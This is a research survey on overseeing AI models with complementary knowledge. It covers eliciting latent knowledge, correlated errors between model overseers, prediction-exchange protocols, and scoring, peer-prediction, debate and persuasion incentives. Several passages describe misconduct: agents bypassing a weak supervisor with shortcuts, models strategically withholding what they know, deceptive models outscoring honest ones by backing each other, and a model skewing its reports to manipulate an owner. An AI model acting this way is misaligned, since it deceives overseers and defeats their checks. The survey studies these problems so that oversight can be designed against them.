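A rise in accuracy after training doesn't by itself show that the model had latent knowledge, because the labels may have taught it something new. This also applies when a strong model is trained on true labels to estimate what it "knows". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two cases by measuring how much information the model has to absorb from its training data.

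Let $\ell_i$ be the model's surprise at the $i$-th label just before training on it, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that label. Let $L$ be the finished model's average surprise on new examples. Excess description length (EDL) is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Suppose a student starts by guessing, with a log loss of 1 bit per label, and ends at 0.2 bits. The EDL is about 8 bits if the loss drops after 10 labels and about 800 bits if it drops after 1,000, although the final accuracy may be the same. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a comparable one, and that controlled experiments link this difference to what the model knew beforehand.

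Another control is to limit how much training can change the model. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Such a small number of parameters has little room to store a new skill, so the model probably already had most of the skill it shows after this training.

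These measures work less well for the kind of fact an overseer is likely to hold, because a small amount of information can be decisive when the student already has everything else it needs. If the owner always kept the diamond on the left, one label could teach this to an efficient student that already tracked the thief. The EDL would be about 1 bit, which looks like elicitation, even though the student had no information about the diamond's location before training.

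Developers can also test whether a model already encodes a fact before training it on that fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned pairings of medical terms and identifiers fastest when it already encoded them but didn't reliably output them. Repeated sampling might reveal such facts, though failing to find one wouldn't prove that the model lacked it.

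In the clearest controls, experimenters determine whether the model already has the knowledge being tested. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals, so researchers testing an elicitation method know the capability is there. A matching control could use facts invented after the model's training, which it can't have known. If weak labels also improved its answers about those facts, some of the improvement would have to come from the labels teaching the model.

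High scores can also come from neither source. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. On a test of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning existing methods. But on mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and on coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. These shortcuts bypassed the weak supervisor. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

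One legitimate method, with a PGR of 0.78, came close to pooling the two models' knowledge. It estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each example, then used Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. But when Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a point, which is within noise. They suspect that their simple way of asking for the model's own preferences gave too weak a signal.

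### When models share their mistakes

Capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, which is bad news if differences between models are useful. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that the more accurate models were, the more their mistakes resembled those of similarly accurate models from other developers, as measured by CAPA. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

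Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a different measure. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

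Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. In tests by Goel and colleagues, models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

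But correlation isn't the only thing that determines how many errors get past a pair of overseers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to separate its effect from that of accuracy. If two overseers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

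$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The table applies this formula to some illustrative cases.

| False claims each overseer accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept | Share of one overseer's errors that the other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% | 55% |

More accurate overseers can therefore let fewer false claims through even if their errors become more alike. But each is then less likely to catch the others' remaining errors.

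Choosing overseers from different model families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that, for one type of probe, pairing across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family.

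They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. The owner could ask two overseers to judge the statements "the thief robbed only the left case" and "the thief robbed only the right case", exactly one of which must be true. If both overseers accept both statements, they must share an error. Once corrected for a tendency to say yes, this check caught 30 to 78 per cent of shared errors in the models' text answers. It misses cases where both overseers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

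It also can't catch an error that comes from a missing fact. In the museum example, if neither model has the information that the cleaner has left, both will consistently answer that nothing suspicious happened. A model from another developer would probably give the same answer, even if its training was very different. Giving either model the staff records would do more to make the second opinion useful than switching to a differently trained model.

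## Pooling knowledge by exchanging predictions or signals

An overseer can give a model staff records because the model can read them, but other knowledge is harder to share. A doctor may notice something about a patient's mood or smell without being able to describe it precisely, and can't read the enormous dataset a diagnostic model learned from. If both are working toward the right diagnosis, they could exchange only their conclusions, or find and share the few facts the other needs.

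### A conversation made only of predictions

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a protocol for two parties who see different features of the same cases. They exchange only predictions of the outcome, so neither has to understand the other's features. This avoids part of the ontology mismatch problem, because the parties only have to agree on what outcome they are predicting.

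The simpler version starts from past cases with known outcomes. Call the two parties the overseer and the model:

1. The overseer fits a predictor to its own information, rounds each prediction to a multiple of $1/m$ (to the nearest tenth if $m = 10$), and sends the model one prediction for each past case.
2. The model sorts the cases into groups according to the overseer's predictions, so that all the cases at 0.3 are together.
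3. Within each group, the model fits a new predictor to its own information. If this lowers the average squared error by more than $1/m^2$, the model uses the new predictor for that group. Otherwise it keeps the overseer's figure.
4. The model sends back its updated predictions, and the overseer does the same with groups based on those.

The overseer and the model stop when an exchange changes nothing, which takes at most $m^2$ rounds. For a new case, they repeat the conversation with the predictors they saved. The overseer's first prediction determines which of the model's predictors to use, that predictor's output determines the overseer's next predictor, and so on.

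The guarantee compares the final prediction $\hat y$ with the best predictor in some class $H$ that sees both sides' information. On the past cases,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2\big] \;\leq\; \min_{h \in H} \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x_M, x_O) - y)^2\big] + 2\,w^{-1}(3/m),$$

where $x_M$ and $x_O$ are the model's and the overseer's features. With enough data, a similar bound holds for new cases.

The function $w$ comes from the "weak learning" condition that the guarantee needs. If a predictor in $H$ beats the best constant guess by $\gamma$, then some predictor available to one party alone must beat that guess by at least $w(\gamma)$, which is positive but may be much smaller than $\gamma$. This must hold for every distribution of cases.

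The condition works because the protocol ends only when neither party can improve much on the agreed figure within any group. If a predictor with both parties' information could improve on it substantially, one party alone could improve on it a little, so the protocol would have continued.

Linear predictors with bounded outputs meet the condition, but the resulting bound is weak. In the most favourable case it covers, the extra term is $4\sqrt{3/m}$. Reducing this to 0.1 requires $m = 4{,}800$ and allows up to 23 million rounds. By comparison, always answering 0.5 to a yes-or-no question gives an error of 0.25.

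A second version handles cases that arrive one at a time in any order, with the truth revealed after each conversation. For linear predictors, halving its bound on the average extra error takes about $2^{56}$ times as many cases. These are worst-case limits, and real conversations may go much faster. Collina and colleagues have not tested the protocol in practice.

### What the conversation adds

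Combining the two sides' first predictions can fail to capture what they know together. Suppose the model's sensor records a faint sign of theft mixed with a lot of electrical interference, while the overseer has a record of the interference alone. Subtracting the interference from the sensor's recording would reveal the theft. But the interference by itself is unrelated to theft, so the overseer's first prediction is the same every night, and no formula for combining the two predictions can recover the information in the overseer's record.

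The overseer and the model can recover this information through conversation. Among nights when the model gives the same figure, the overseer can see that theft is less likely when there is more interference, and adjust the figure. Collina and colleagues use a linear example with this structure to prove that interaction is sometimes necessary.

The sensor reading and the interference record are informational complements, because the overseer's record has the same distribution whether or not a theft happened. So the protocol can pool at least some complements. The weak learning condition is strictly weaker than the substitutes condition that Collina and colleagues define for classes of predictors.

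They apply the same reasoning to the ideal reasoners of the agreement theorems. Whatever prior two reasoners share, if they talk for long enough, their prediction will be at least about as accurate as the best bounded linear function of their pooled information. Unlike the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues, this result does not assume that the reasoners' signals are substitutes. However, the best prediction from the pooled information may be much more accurate than any linear function of it.

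### Trying the protocol on the two cases

Suppose the owner chooses the diamond's case by tossing a fair coin, and the owner and the security model have records of many past nights with known outcomes. The owner's information doesn't help predict whether the diamond is gone, so the owner's first prediction is 0.5 every night. All the nights therefore fall into one group, and knowing which case the thief robbed doesn't help predict the outcome within that group either. The model also predicts 0.5, and the protocol stops.

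The weak learning condition fails here because neither party alone can beat a constant guess, although a predictor with both facts would have no error. Collina and colleagues prove that their approach requires this condition, because whenever it fails, there are cases in which neither party can improve on the agreed predictions but a joint predictor could.

Restricting $H$ to linear predictors makes the condition true again, but the best linear predictor of whether $M = O$ also predicts 0.5 every night. The protocol therefore meets its guarantee with an answer that is useless to the owner.

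The result changes if the diamond is on the left on 80 per cent of nights. From the past outcomes, the model learns to predict 0.8 after a robbery on the left and 0.2 after one on the right. These predictions divide the nights into two groups for the owner, and within each group the diamond's location determines whether it is gone. The owner's next prediction is therefore right every time, even though neither party has mentioned a case or a robbery.

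Rounding may hide a weaker hint. If the diamond is on the left on 54 per cent of nights, the model's information lowers the squared error by only 0.0016. With $m = 10$, the protocol ignores improvements below 0.01, so it stops with the prediction at 0.5. Raising $m$ to 30 would allow the protocol to detect the hint, but would also raise the limit on rounds from 100 to 900.

With a fair coin, no value of $m$ helps, so the model has to send something other than a prediction about the diamond. One bit indicating which case it believes the thief robbed is enough. The owner can sort the past nights by that bit and learn what the diamond's location means in each group. Alternatively, the owner could send the model the location.

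Collina and colleagues' protocol does not include this extra message, and someone has to choose it. If the model has 1,000 yes-or-no facts and one of them matters, the overseer and the model could try each one in turn. If the answer depends on a combination of two facts, they have 499,500 pairs to try, and some will seem useful by chance.

The two parties also need true outcomes to learn from. If the past outcomes came from misleading footage, they would learn to predict what the footage showed, just as a human simulator does. The protocol therefore pools knowledge only about questions that somebody can eventually check, and it leaves the basic difficulty of ELK unsolved. It also assumes that both parties take part honestly.

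### The cost of agreeing on many questions

An overseer may not have time for long conversations about everything a model does. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how the necessary communication grows when $N$ agents, both people and AI systems, have to agree on $M$ tasks. The agents may start with different priors, but for every task, their estimates must end up within $\varepsilon$ of each other with high probability.

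In the worst case, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Unlimited computing power doesn't lower it.

For one overseer, one model, 1,000 tasks and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is roughly 27,000 bits, ignoring the unknown constant factor. At ten seconds per bit, the conversation would last about 74 hours.

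Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the largest number of possible states in any task and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, so for one task, one overseer and one model this term is about four million. The two could state all twenty facts in twenty bits, if they knew which facts mattered and had words for them.

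The dependence on $D$ is unavoidable for methods in which the agents first construct a common prior and each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor. The lower bound for these methods has an additional term proportional to $D$ and to the distance between the agents' priors. An overseer whose initial assumptions differ greatly from the model's may therefore need much more communication to reach agreement.

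Nayebi concludes that people can't expect to align AI systems with every human value separately, and should agree on a small set of objectives. The lower bound supports this conclusion for the hardest collections of tasks, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks require as much communication. Many ordinary tasks share structure, so settling one may help settle others.

An overseer with only a few hours should involve few parties and concentrate on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. Nayebi similarly concludes that oversight should concentrate on safety-critical situations, because when there are many possible situations and limited samples, training will cover too few of the rare ones that cause large losses.

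This advice is sensible, but an overseer with complementary information may not be able to tell which situations those are. The museum's owner, for example, had no reason to ask about badges.

Nayebi's bounds also cover only the resources needed to reach agreement. In the two-case example with a fair coin, the owner and the model agree before they exchange anything.

### Measuring what one side's information adds

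The alternative is to look for the particular facts that one side has and the other needs. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much one agent's information could improve another's decisions. They use this measure to adapt SHAP, a common technique that divides credit for a model's prediction among its input features, so that it highlights information that complements what the person already uses. In their study of people making decisions with AI help, adding these explanations to the AI's predictions reduced errors more than adding ordinary SHAP explanations did.

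An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), applied a similar measure to deepfake video detection. It found that people made little use of some valuable signals that the AI used. Such a measure can therefore identify information that a person has seen but not used, as well as information they never had.

The 2024 paper divides credit among several pieces of information using the Shapley value, which averages what each piece adds over every order in which someone could learn them. In the two-case example with a fair coin, whichever fact comes first adds nothing and the second raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 100 per cent, so each fact gets 25 percentage points of credit.

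How much a signal adds depends heavily on what counts as the other side's information. The 2024 paper measures what a signal adds to a person's decision or an AI's prediction, but a prediction may reveal much less than the information behind it. The table shows the two-case example when the owner speaks first in the protocol and both sides round their predictions to the nearest tenth. The last two columns give the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from learning where the diamond was.

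| Nights with the diamond on the left | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy after the protocol | Gain over the model's exact prediction | Gain over knowing which case the thief robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 54% | 54% | 50% | 46 | 46 |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

With a fair coin, the model's prediction is always 50 per cent, so the owner's fact seems worthless when considered alongside that prediction. The owner's fact is useful only when considered alongside the model's fact. A search for missing signals can therefore fail for the same reason as a conversation in which the parties exchange only predictions.

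### Training a language model to find the missing signals

Guo and colleagues' COMPLLLM system, mentioned earlier, searches one party's text for findings that would improve on another party's recommendation. In the chest X-ray example, the text is the radiologist's report and the recommendation is the vision model's estimate of the chance of heart dysfunction. Blood tests provide the true outcomes.

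First, the language model Qwen3-8B lists the findings that occur in the reports and marks which patients have each one. A regression then estimates how likely the disease is, given the findings and the recommendation. For each patient, the researchers pick the smallest set of findings that improves the decision as much as possible. They fine-tune a copy of Qwen3-8B to produce these sets, then train it further with reinforcement learning.

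Let $z$ be the recommendation and $s$ the set of findings that the language model extracts. Write $u(s,z)$ for the payoff, given the patient's true condition, of the decision that looks best with both, and $u(z)$ for the payoff with the recommendation alone. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if no finding would help and } s \text{ is empty,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{u(s,z) - u(z)}{\alpha} & \text{if some finding would help and the report supports all of } s, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

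where $\alpha$ is the gain from the set chosen for that patient in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the vision model gives a sick patient a 40 per cent chance of disease and a finding in the report raises this to 70 per cent, the best decision changes from wrong to right and the language model earns the full reward. It earns nothing for inventing findings, or for adding findings when the recommendation needs no correction.

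To check whether COMPLLLM finds the right signals, Guo and colleagues built a test with a known answer. They generated outcomes from a full set of findings in the reports, and recommendations from the same set without fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. They scored how well each method identified patients with these two findings, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. COMPLLLM scored 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative.

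COMPLLLM scored 0.98 on a looser measure of whether the extracted findings resembled the missing ones, but a model prompted with a few examples scored 0.95. It seems fairly easy to name the right kind of finding and harder to match it to the right patients.

With the real vision model and blood tests, COMPLLLM's signals significantly improved the best achievable accuracy. They did about as well as a model trained to predict the disease directly from the report and the recommendation. A cardiologist and an internist reviewed six patients' cases between them and mostly agreed with the signals. The cardiologist noticed that COMPLLLM had missed one patient's history of heart problems, and both doctors considered one signal only half relevant.

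COMPLLLM could in principle help with ELK if the two sides swapped roles. The text would be the security model's logs, the recommendation would be the owner's estimate, and the system would search the logs for facts the owner needs. But with a fair coin, it would find that "the thief robbed the left case" adds nothing to the owner's estimate of 50 per cent. The developers would also have to give the system the diamond's location on each training night.

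The choice of statistical model also affects how valuable a signal appears. Guo and colleagues evaluate the signals by fitting a logistic regression to the findings and the recommendation. A regression that only adds up separate effects would miss the value of the owner's fact, as a single linear probe would, even when the diamond is on the left 80 per cent of the time. The protocol of Collina and colleagues avoids this by sorting cases into groups first.

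### Whether to exchange predictions or signals

Predictions take little bandwidth to send, and the two parties don't need a common vocabulary. But the protocol may require many rounds, and each party has to learn from past cases how to respond to the other's figures. A computer can do this by regression, but a human overseer would have to learn, for example, how to revise a judgment about a patient's mood when the model's estimate is 0.3 rather than 0.4.

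People may struggle to use even one such figure. Guo and colleagues asked 232 people to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic, counting the majority view of all annotators as correct. Every participant saw a recommendation based on the judgments of one demographic group. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time with only this recommendation, 48.2 per cent when they also saw a direct prediction from the best-informed model, and 60.9 per cent when they saw COMPLLLM's signals instead of that prediction. This supports giving people signals, though the prediction was a single figure and not part of an exchange.

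Signals are also easier to check than predictions. An owner who reads that the thief robbed the left case can look for other evidence of the robbery and combine the signal with private knowledge, whereas a prediction that changes from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the owner nothing to investigate.

Signals can help even when the decision-maker has already read the text they come from. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, a language model predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. It was 76.6 per cent accurate with the paper and its reviews, and 78.9 per cent accurate when it also had COMPLLLM's signals from those reviews. An ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from the signals, but a real one can overlook the importance of something it has read.

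The main weakness of signals is that someone has to put them into words and recognise them as relevant. COMPLLLM can't extract a doctor's impression that nobody wrote down, though the doctor's predictions might still reflect it. COMPLLLM also misses any finding left out by the model that lists the candidates, and it discards findings that are too rare for reliable statistics. A single former cleaner's badge would almost certainly be too rare, as would an unusual allergy that matters for only a few patients.

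An overseer could first exchange predictions with the model, then ask for signals if the exchange ends in an uncertain prediction. This would work in the two-case example, where an answer of 50 per cent suggests that information may be missing, but it would fail in the museum example, where the owner and the model would both confidently predict that nothing was wrong.

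## Incentives to disclose when the model has aims of its own

Exchanging predictions or signals works only if both sides take part honestly, and a model that maximises its own reward may get more of it by revealing less. Economic research on how self-interested people decide what to reveal suggests that a model has unusually strong reasons to withhold what it knows when its information complements the overseer's. The overseer can weaken some of these reasons by changing what it rewards, whom it asks and what it discloses.

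### Paying for accurate forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a reward. The rule is *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected reward by stating the probability they believe. For example, let $y$ be 1 if the diamond is gone and 0 if it is safe, and let a forecast of $q$ receive a reward of $1 - (y-q)^2$. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the diamond being gone has an expected reward of 0.79 if it forecasts 0.7, 0.75 if it forecasts 0.5, and 0.70 if it forecasts 1. A reward of $1 - |y-q|$ isn't proper, because the same model's expected reward would be 0.58 for an honest forecast and 0.70 for a forecast of 1, so it would learn to exaggerate.

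A proper scoring rule encourages an honest answer to the question the overseer asked, but gives the model no reason to mention anything else. In the two-case example with a fair coin, the model's expected score is 0.75 if it answers 50 per cent, whether or not it also reports which case the thief robbed.

### Why a model might wait

An overseer might instead pay the model for improving on what people already believed. Prediction markets work this way. Traders take turns changing a single public probability, and a trader who moves it from $p_{t-1}$ to $p_t$ eventually receives

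$$S(p_t, y) - S(p_{t-1}, y),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule.

Chen and Waggoner prove that traders whose signals are substitutes reveal them at once, while traders whose signals are complements wait as long as they can. This holds in equilibrium, when no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy. The theorems use the strong definitions of substitutes and complements, and they assume that an honest forecast reveals the information behind it.

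The simplest case is when the model trades first, the owner second and the model again last. The owner has only one turn, so it does best to forecast honestly, and the model's last forecast will reflect everything the two know. Their total profit is therefore fixed, so the model profits most when the owner's share is smallest. Revealing the model's signal first would make the owner's signal less valuable if the two signals are substitutes, and more valuable if they are complements.

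With fair coins and the log scoring rule, a model that announces which case the thief robbed leaves the probability at 50 per cent and earns nothing. The owner now has both facts, moves the probability to 0 or 100 per cent, and earns the full bit. If the owner announces the diamond's location first, the model earns the full bit instead.

With even odds, traders who state only probabilities would reveal nothing here. Slightly uneven odds solve this, as they do for the agreement theorems, so we assume that the owner and the thief each choose the left case 51 per cent of the time. The table shows the model's expected profit in bits, with the earlier example of two independent reports for comparison.

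| What the two sides know | Model reveals on its first turn | Model waits for its last turn |
|---|---|---|
| One report each, right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| $M$ and $O$, with 51% odds | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

With the two reports, the model does better by speaking first. With the two cases, it earns over 3,000 times as much by waiting.

Chen and Waggoner find the same pattern in a model of question-and-answer websites, where a user wins by posting the answer that finally satisfies the person asking. Users should post early if their information is substitutable, but let others post first if it is complementary. They also show that market designers cannot always solve this problem by choosing a scoring rule that turns the signals into substitutes.

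The overseer could give the model only one turn, since traders always forecast honestly on their last turn. With fair coins, though, the owner would have to disclose the diamond's location first, or the model's one forecast would be useless. The overseer could also reward the model for the accuracy of the final forecast, regardless of who improved it. The traders' separate profits add up to this total, so the overseer would reward the same improvement without making the two sides compete for it. This seems the better remedy when the overseer and the model are working on the same problem, though somebody must still learn the truth eventually.

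### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction rewards a report for helping a third party predict what someone else will report, so it doesn't require anyone to learn the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models.

Better-informed people can often predict the answers of less-informed people, but the reverse is harder. Slides by Qiu and colleagues for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, illustrate this with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate while rolling once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that other people will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four.

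In each round, one model is the source, another is the target, and a third, the expert, predicts the target's answer before and after reading the source's. If their answers are $A_s$ and $A_t$, the source earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

where $P$ is the expert's probability. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's actual answer from 25 to 50 per cent, the source earns 1 bit. The expert earns a log score for its own predictions, which gives it a reason to make them carefully.

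Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. They also prove a version for models whose priors differ, provided that the groups of participants and experts are large and both are drawn from the same population. For example, if there are four possible answers and the two constants that limit how much beliefs vary add up to 2, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

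The experiments used far fewer models and still gave encouraging results. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour whichever answer in each pair had the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about sixty times smaller than the model. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

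Peer prediction distinguished honest from deceptive models best when the expert was much weaker than the models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source's answers, while a strong expert can work out most answers alone and so learns little from the source. But the scores' correlation with accuracy varied widely by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for overseers who need particular facts from a model rather than a chain of reasoning.

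Deceptive models can also support each other. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once half the group was deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### When only one model has the crucial fact

According to the slides, a model earns nothing by reporting a fact if it knows that the fact tells the expert nothing about anyone else's answer. This problem is especially serious for complementary information. The proposed remedy is a group so large and diverse that no model can be sure it is the only one with a given fact. The presenter calls this a heuristic and is not satisfied with it.

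With a shared prior, an honest source's expected reward is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, so peer prediction rewards overlapping information. Two models that each have one of the independent reports about the diamond would earn about 0.1 bits each. The security model's report of which case the thief robbed and the owner's report of where the diamond was together answer the question, but each would earn nothing because neither helps predict the other.

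The owner could install a second security model that also tracks the thief. Each model's report would then predict the other's perfectly, and both would earn 1 bit. But they would earn just as much if both reported what the camera showed, so peer prediction wouldn't favour a direct translator over a human simulator.

If the owner eventually learns whether the diamond is gone, no second model is necessary. The owner knows where the diamond was, so they can then work out which case the thief robbed and reward the model for having named the right one, even though knowing the case would not, on its own, have helped predict whether the diamond would be gone.

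### Debate before a judge with private knowledge

Debate is another way to use one model against another. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because false claims should be harder to defend than to refute. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) explains this reasoning and then challenges it.

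*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual theoretical case for debate. In this setting, the question determines the right answer, which an AI can compute easily and a person can't. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge who only checks the transcript can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Many of these problems seem far too hard to check directly.

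This account doesn't cover a judge with private knowledge, because the right answer then depends on something the debaters can't see. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension of its formal model and describes it as particularly relevant to questions about human preferences. It also suggests adding a judge who asks questions during the debate.

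In the two-case example, suppose both debaters know which case the thief robbed, only the judge knows where the diamond was, and the odds are even. The debater arguing that the diamond is gone could falsely claim that the thief robbed the right-hand case. The lie would help that debater if the diamond was in the right-hand case and hurt if it was in the left-hand one, but the debater doesn't know which. Neither debater gains on average by lying, so a small penalty for claims that later prove false would be enough to make them honest.

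This protection weakens if both debaters know that the diamond is usually on the left. Whatever happened, the one arguing "gone" will claim that the thief robbed the left case, and the one arguing "safe" will claim that the thief robbed the right case. The judge then has to decide whom to believe about the robbery, as in an ordinary debate.

In the museum example, debate would work much like William_S's proposal to reward a critic for raising alarming facts, except that the owner could interrupt to say the cleaner had left. But a debate has limited time, and neither debater knows which of several thousand door events to mention first.

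### Persuading someone who has private knowledge

Economists have studied a similar problem with one informed adviser instead of two debaters. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for what to say in each situation. The receiver, who knows the rule, hears the message and chooses an action. The sender can influence the receiver by deciding how much each message reveals.

Suppose the security model's maker earns a fee whenever the owner calls the police, so the model favours calls. The owner will call only if there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the diamond is gone. The diamond and the thief are equally likely to be at either case.

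If the model knows that the diamond was on the left, it can report a robbery on the left whenever one happens there, and also on two-thirds of the nights when the thief robs the right side. A report of "left" is then true exactly 60 per cent of the time. The owner calls the police on 83 per cent of nights, although the diamond is gone on only 50 per cent.

The model can't do this if it doesn't know where the diamond was. A message that makes a robbery on the left seem likely will alarm the owner only if the diamond was there, and the same is true of the right. The owner will call on at most half of the nights, whatever rule the model chooses. The model can reach that maximum by always telling the truth.

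The owner's secret therefore protects against a model that wants too many calls, but it doesn't help with one that wants too few. That model can give its honest probability of 50 per cent every night, and the owner will never call. Requiring it to answer "left" or "right" wouldn't be enough, because it could choose at random. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists a related open problem: whether limiting the form of a message can make a sender known to be misaligned reveal more.

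The model might ask the owner where the diamond was. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) prove in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that asking gains the sender (here, the model) nothing if the receiver (the owner) chooses between two actions and both sides' payoffs depend linearly on the unknown state. Receivers can lie about what they know to get more useful information, so tailoring advice to their answers achieves no more than giving everyone the same advice. The result fails if the receiver has more than two actions or a payoff that is nonlinear in the state. An owner who can also lock the building or send a guard might therefore reveal something useful to a manipulative model by answering its questions.

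The owner may also reveal secrets through their actions. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender that doesn't know how its receiver gets outside information but sees the receiver's actions over many rounds. A security model in this position might learn that the owner usually puts the diamond on the left, but it couldn't learn the result of tonight's coin toss.

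### Several advisers with different biases

An owner who can't find an aligned adviser might consult several misaligned ones. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this is as good as having an aligned one. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ when the truth is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be adviser $i$'s payoff. The main condition is that there are non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and every truth

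$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \leq \varepsilon.$$

In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' interests is close to the user's. No single adviser's interests have to be close, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models. Each model's objective rewards the patient's recovery but also favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every relevant company sponsors a model, the commercial biases can cancel out in the average.

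Under this condition, the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in every equilibrium compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. The theorem also requires that an aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action. Suppose instead that the user lost more than $2\varepsilon$. If any one adviser switched to the advice an aligned adviser would give, the user would choose the best action. This would raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser would gain by switching, and the original situation was not an equilibrium.

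This theorem still applies when the advisers hold complementary information, as long as they can say which case the thief robbed. Suppose one adviser's maker earns a fee for each police visit, another's earns an equal bonus for each night without one, and both advisers otherwise share the owner's interests. The average of their payoffs is the owner's payoff plus a constant, so competition should give the owner the answer based on their pooled information. If the advisers cared only about the fee and the bonus, the theorem's condition would fail, because no average of those two interests depends on whether the diamond is gone.

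How the user talks to the advisers matters too. Collina and colleagues also study a user who only announces the expected payoff of each action and then usually chooses the best one. Their guarantee for this user requires substitutes, because it relies on the theorem that agreement implies accuracy. It is also very weak, since even with two actions, keeping the error in the estimated payoffs below 0.1 with 90 per cent probability takes up to 60 trillion rounds.

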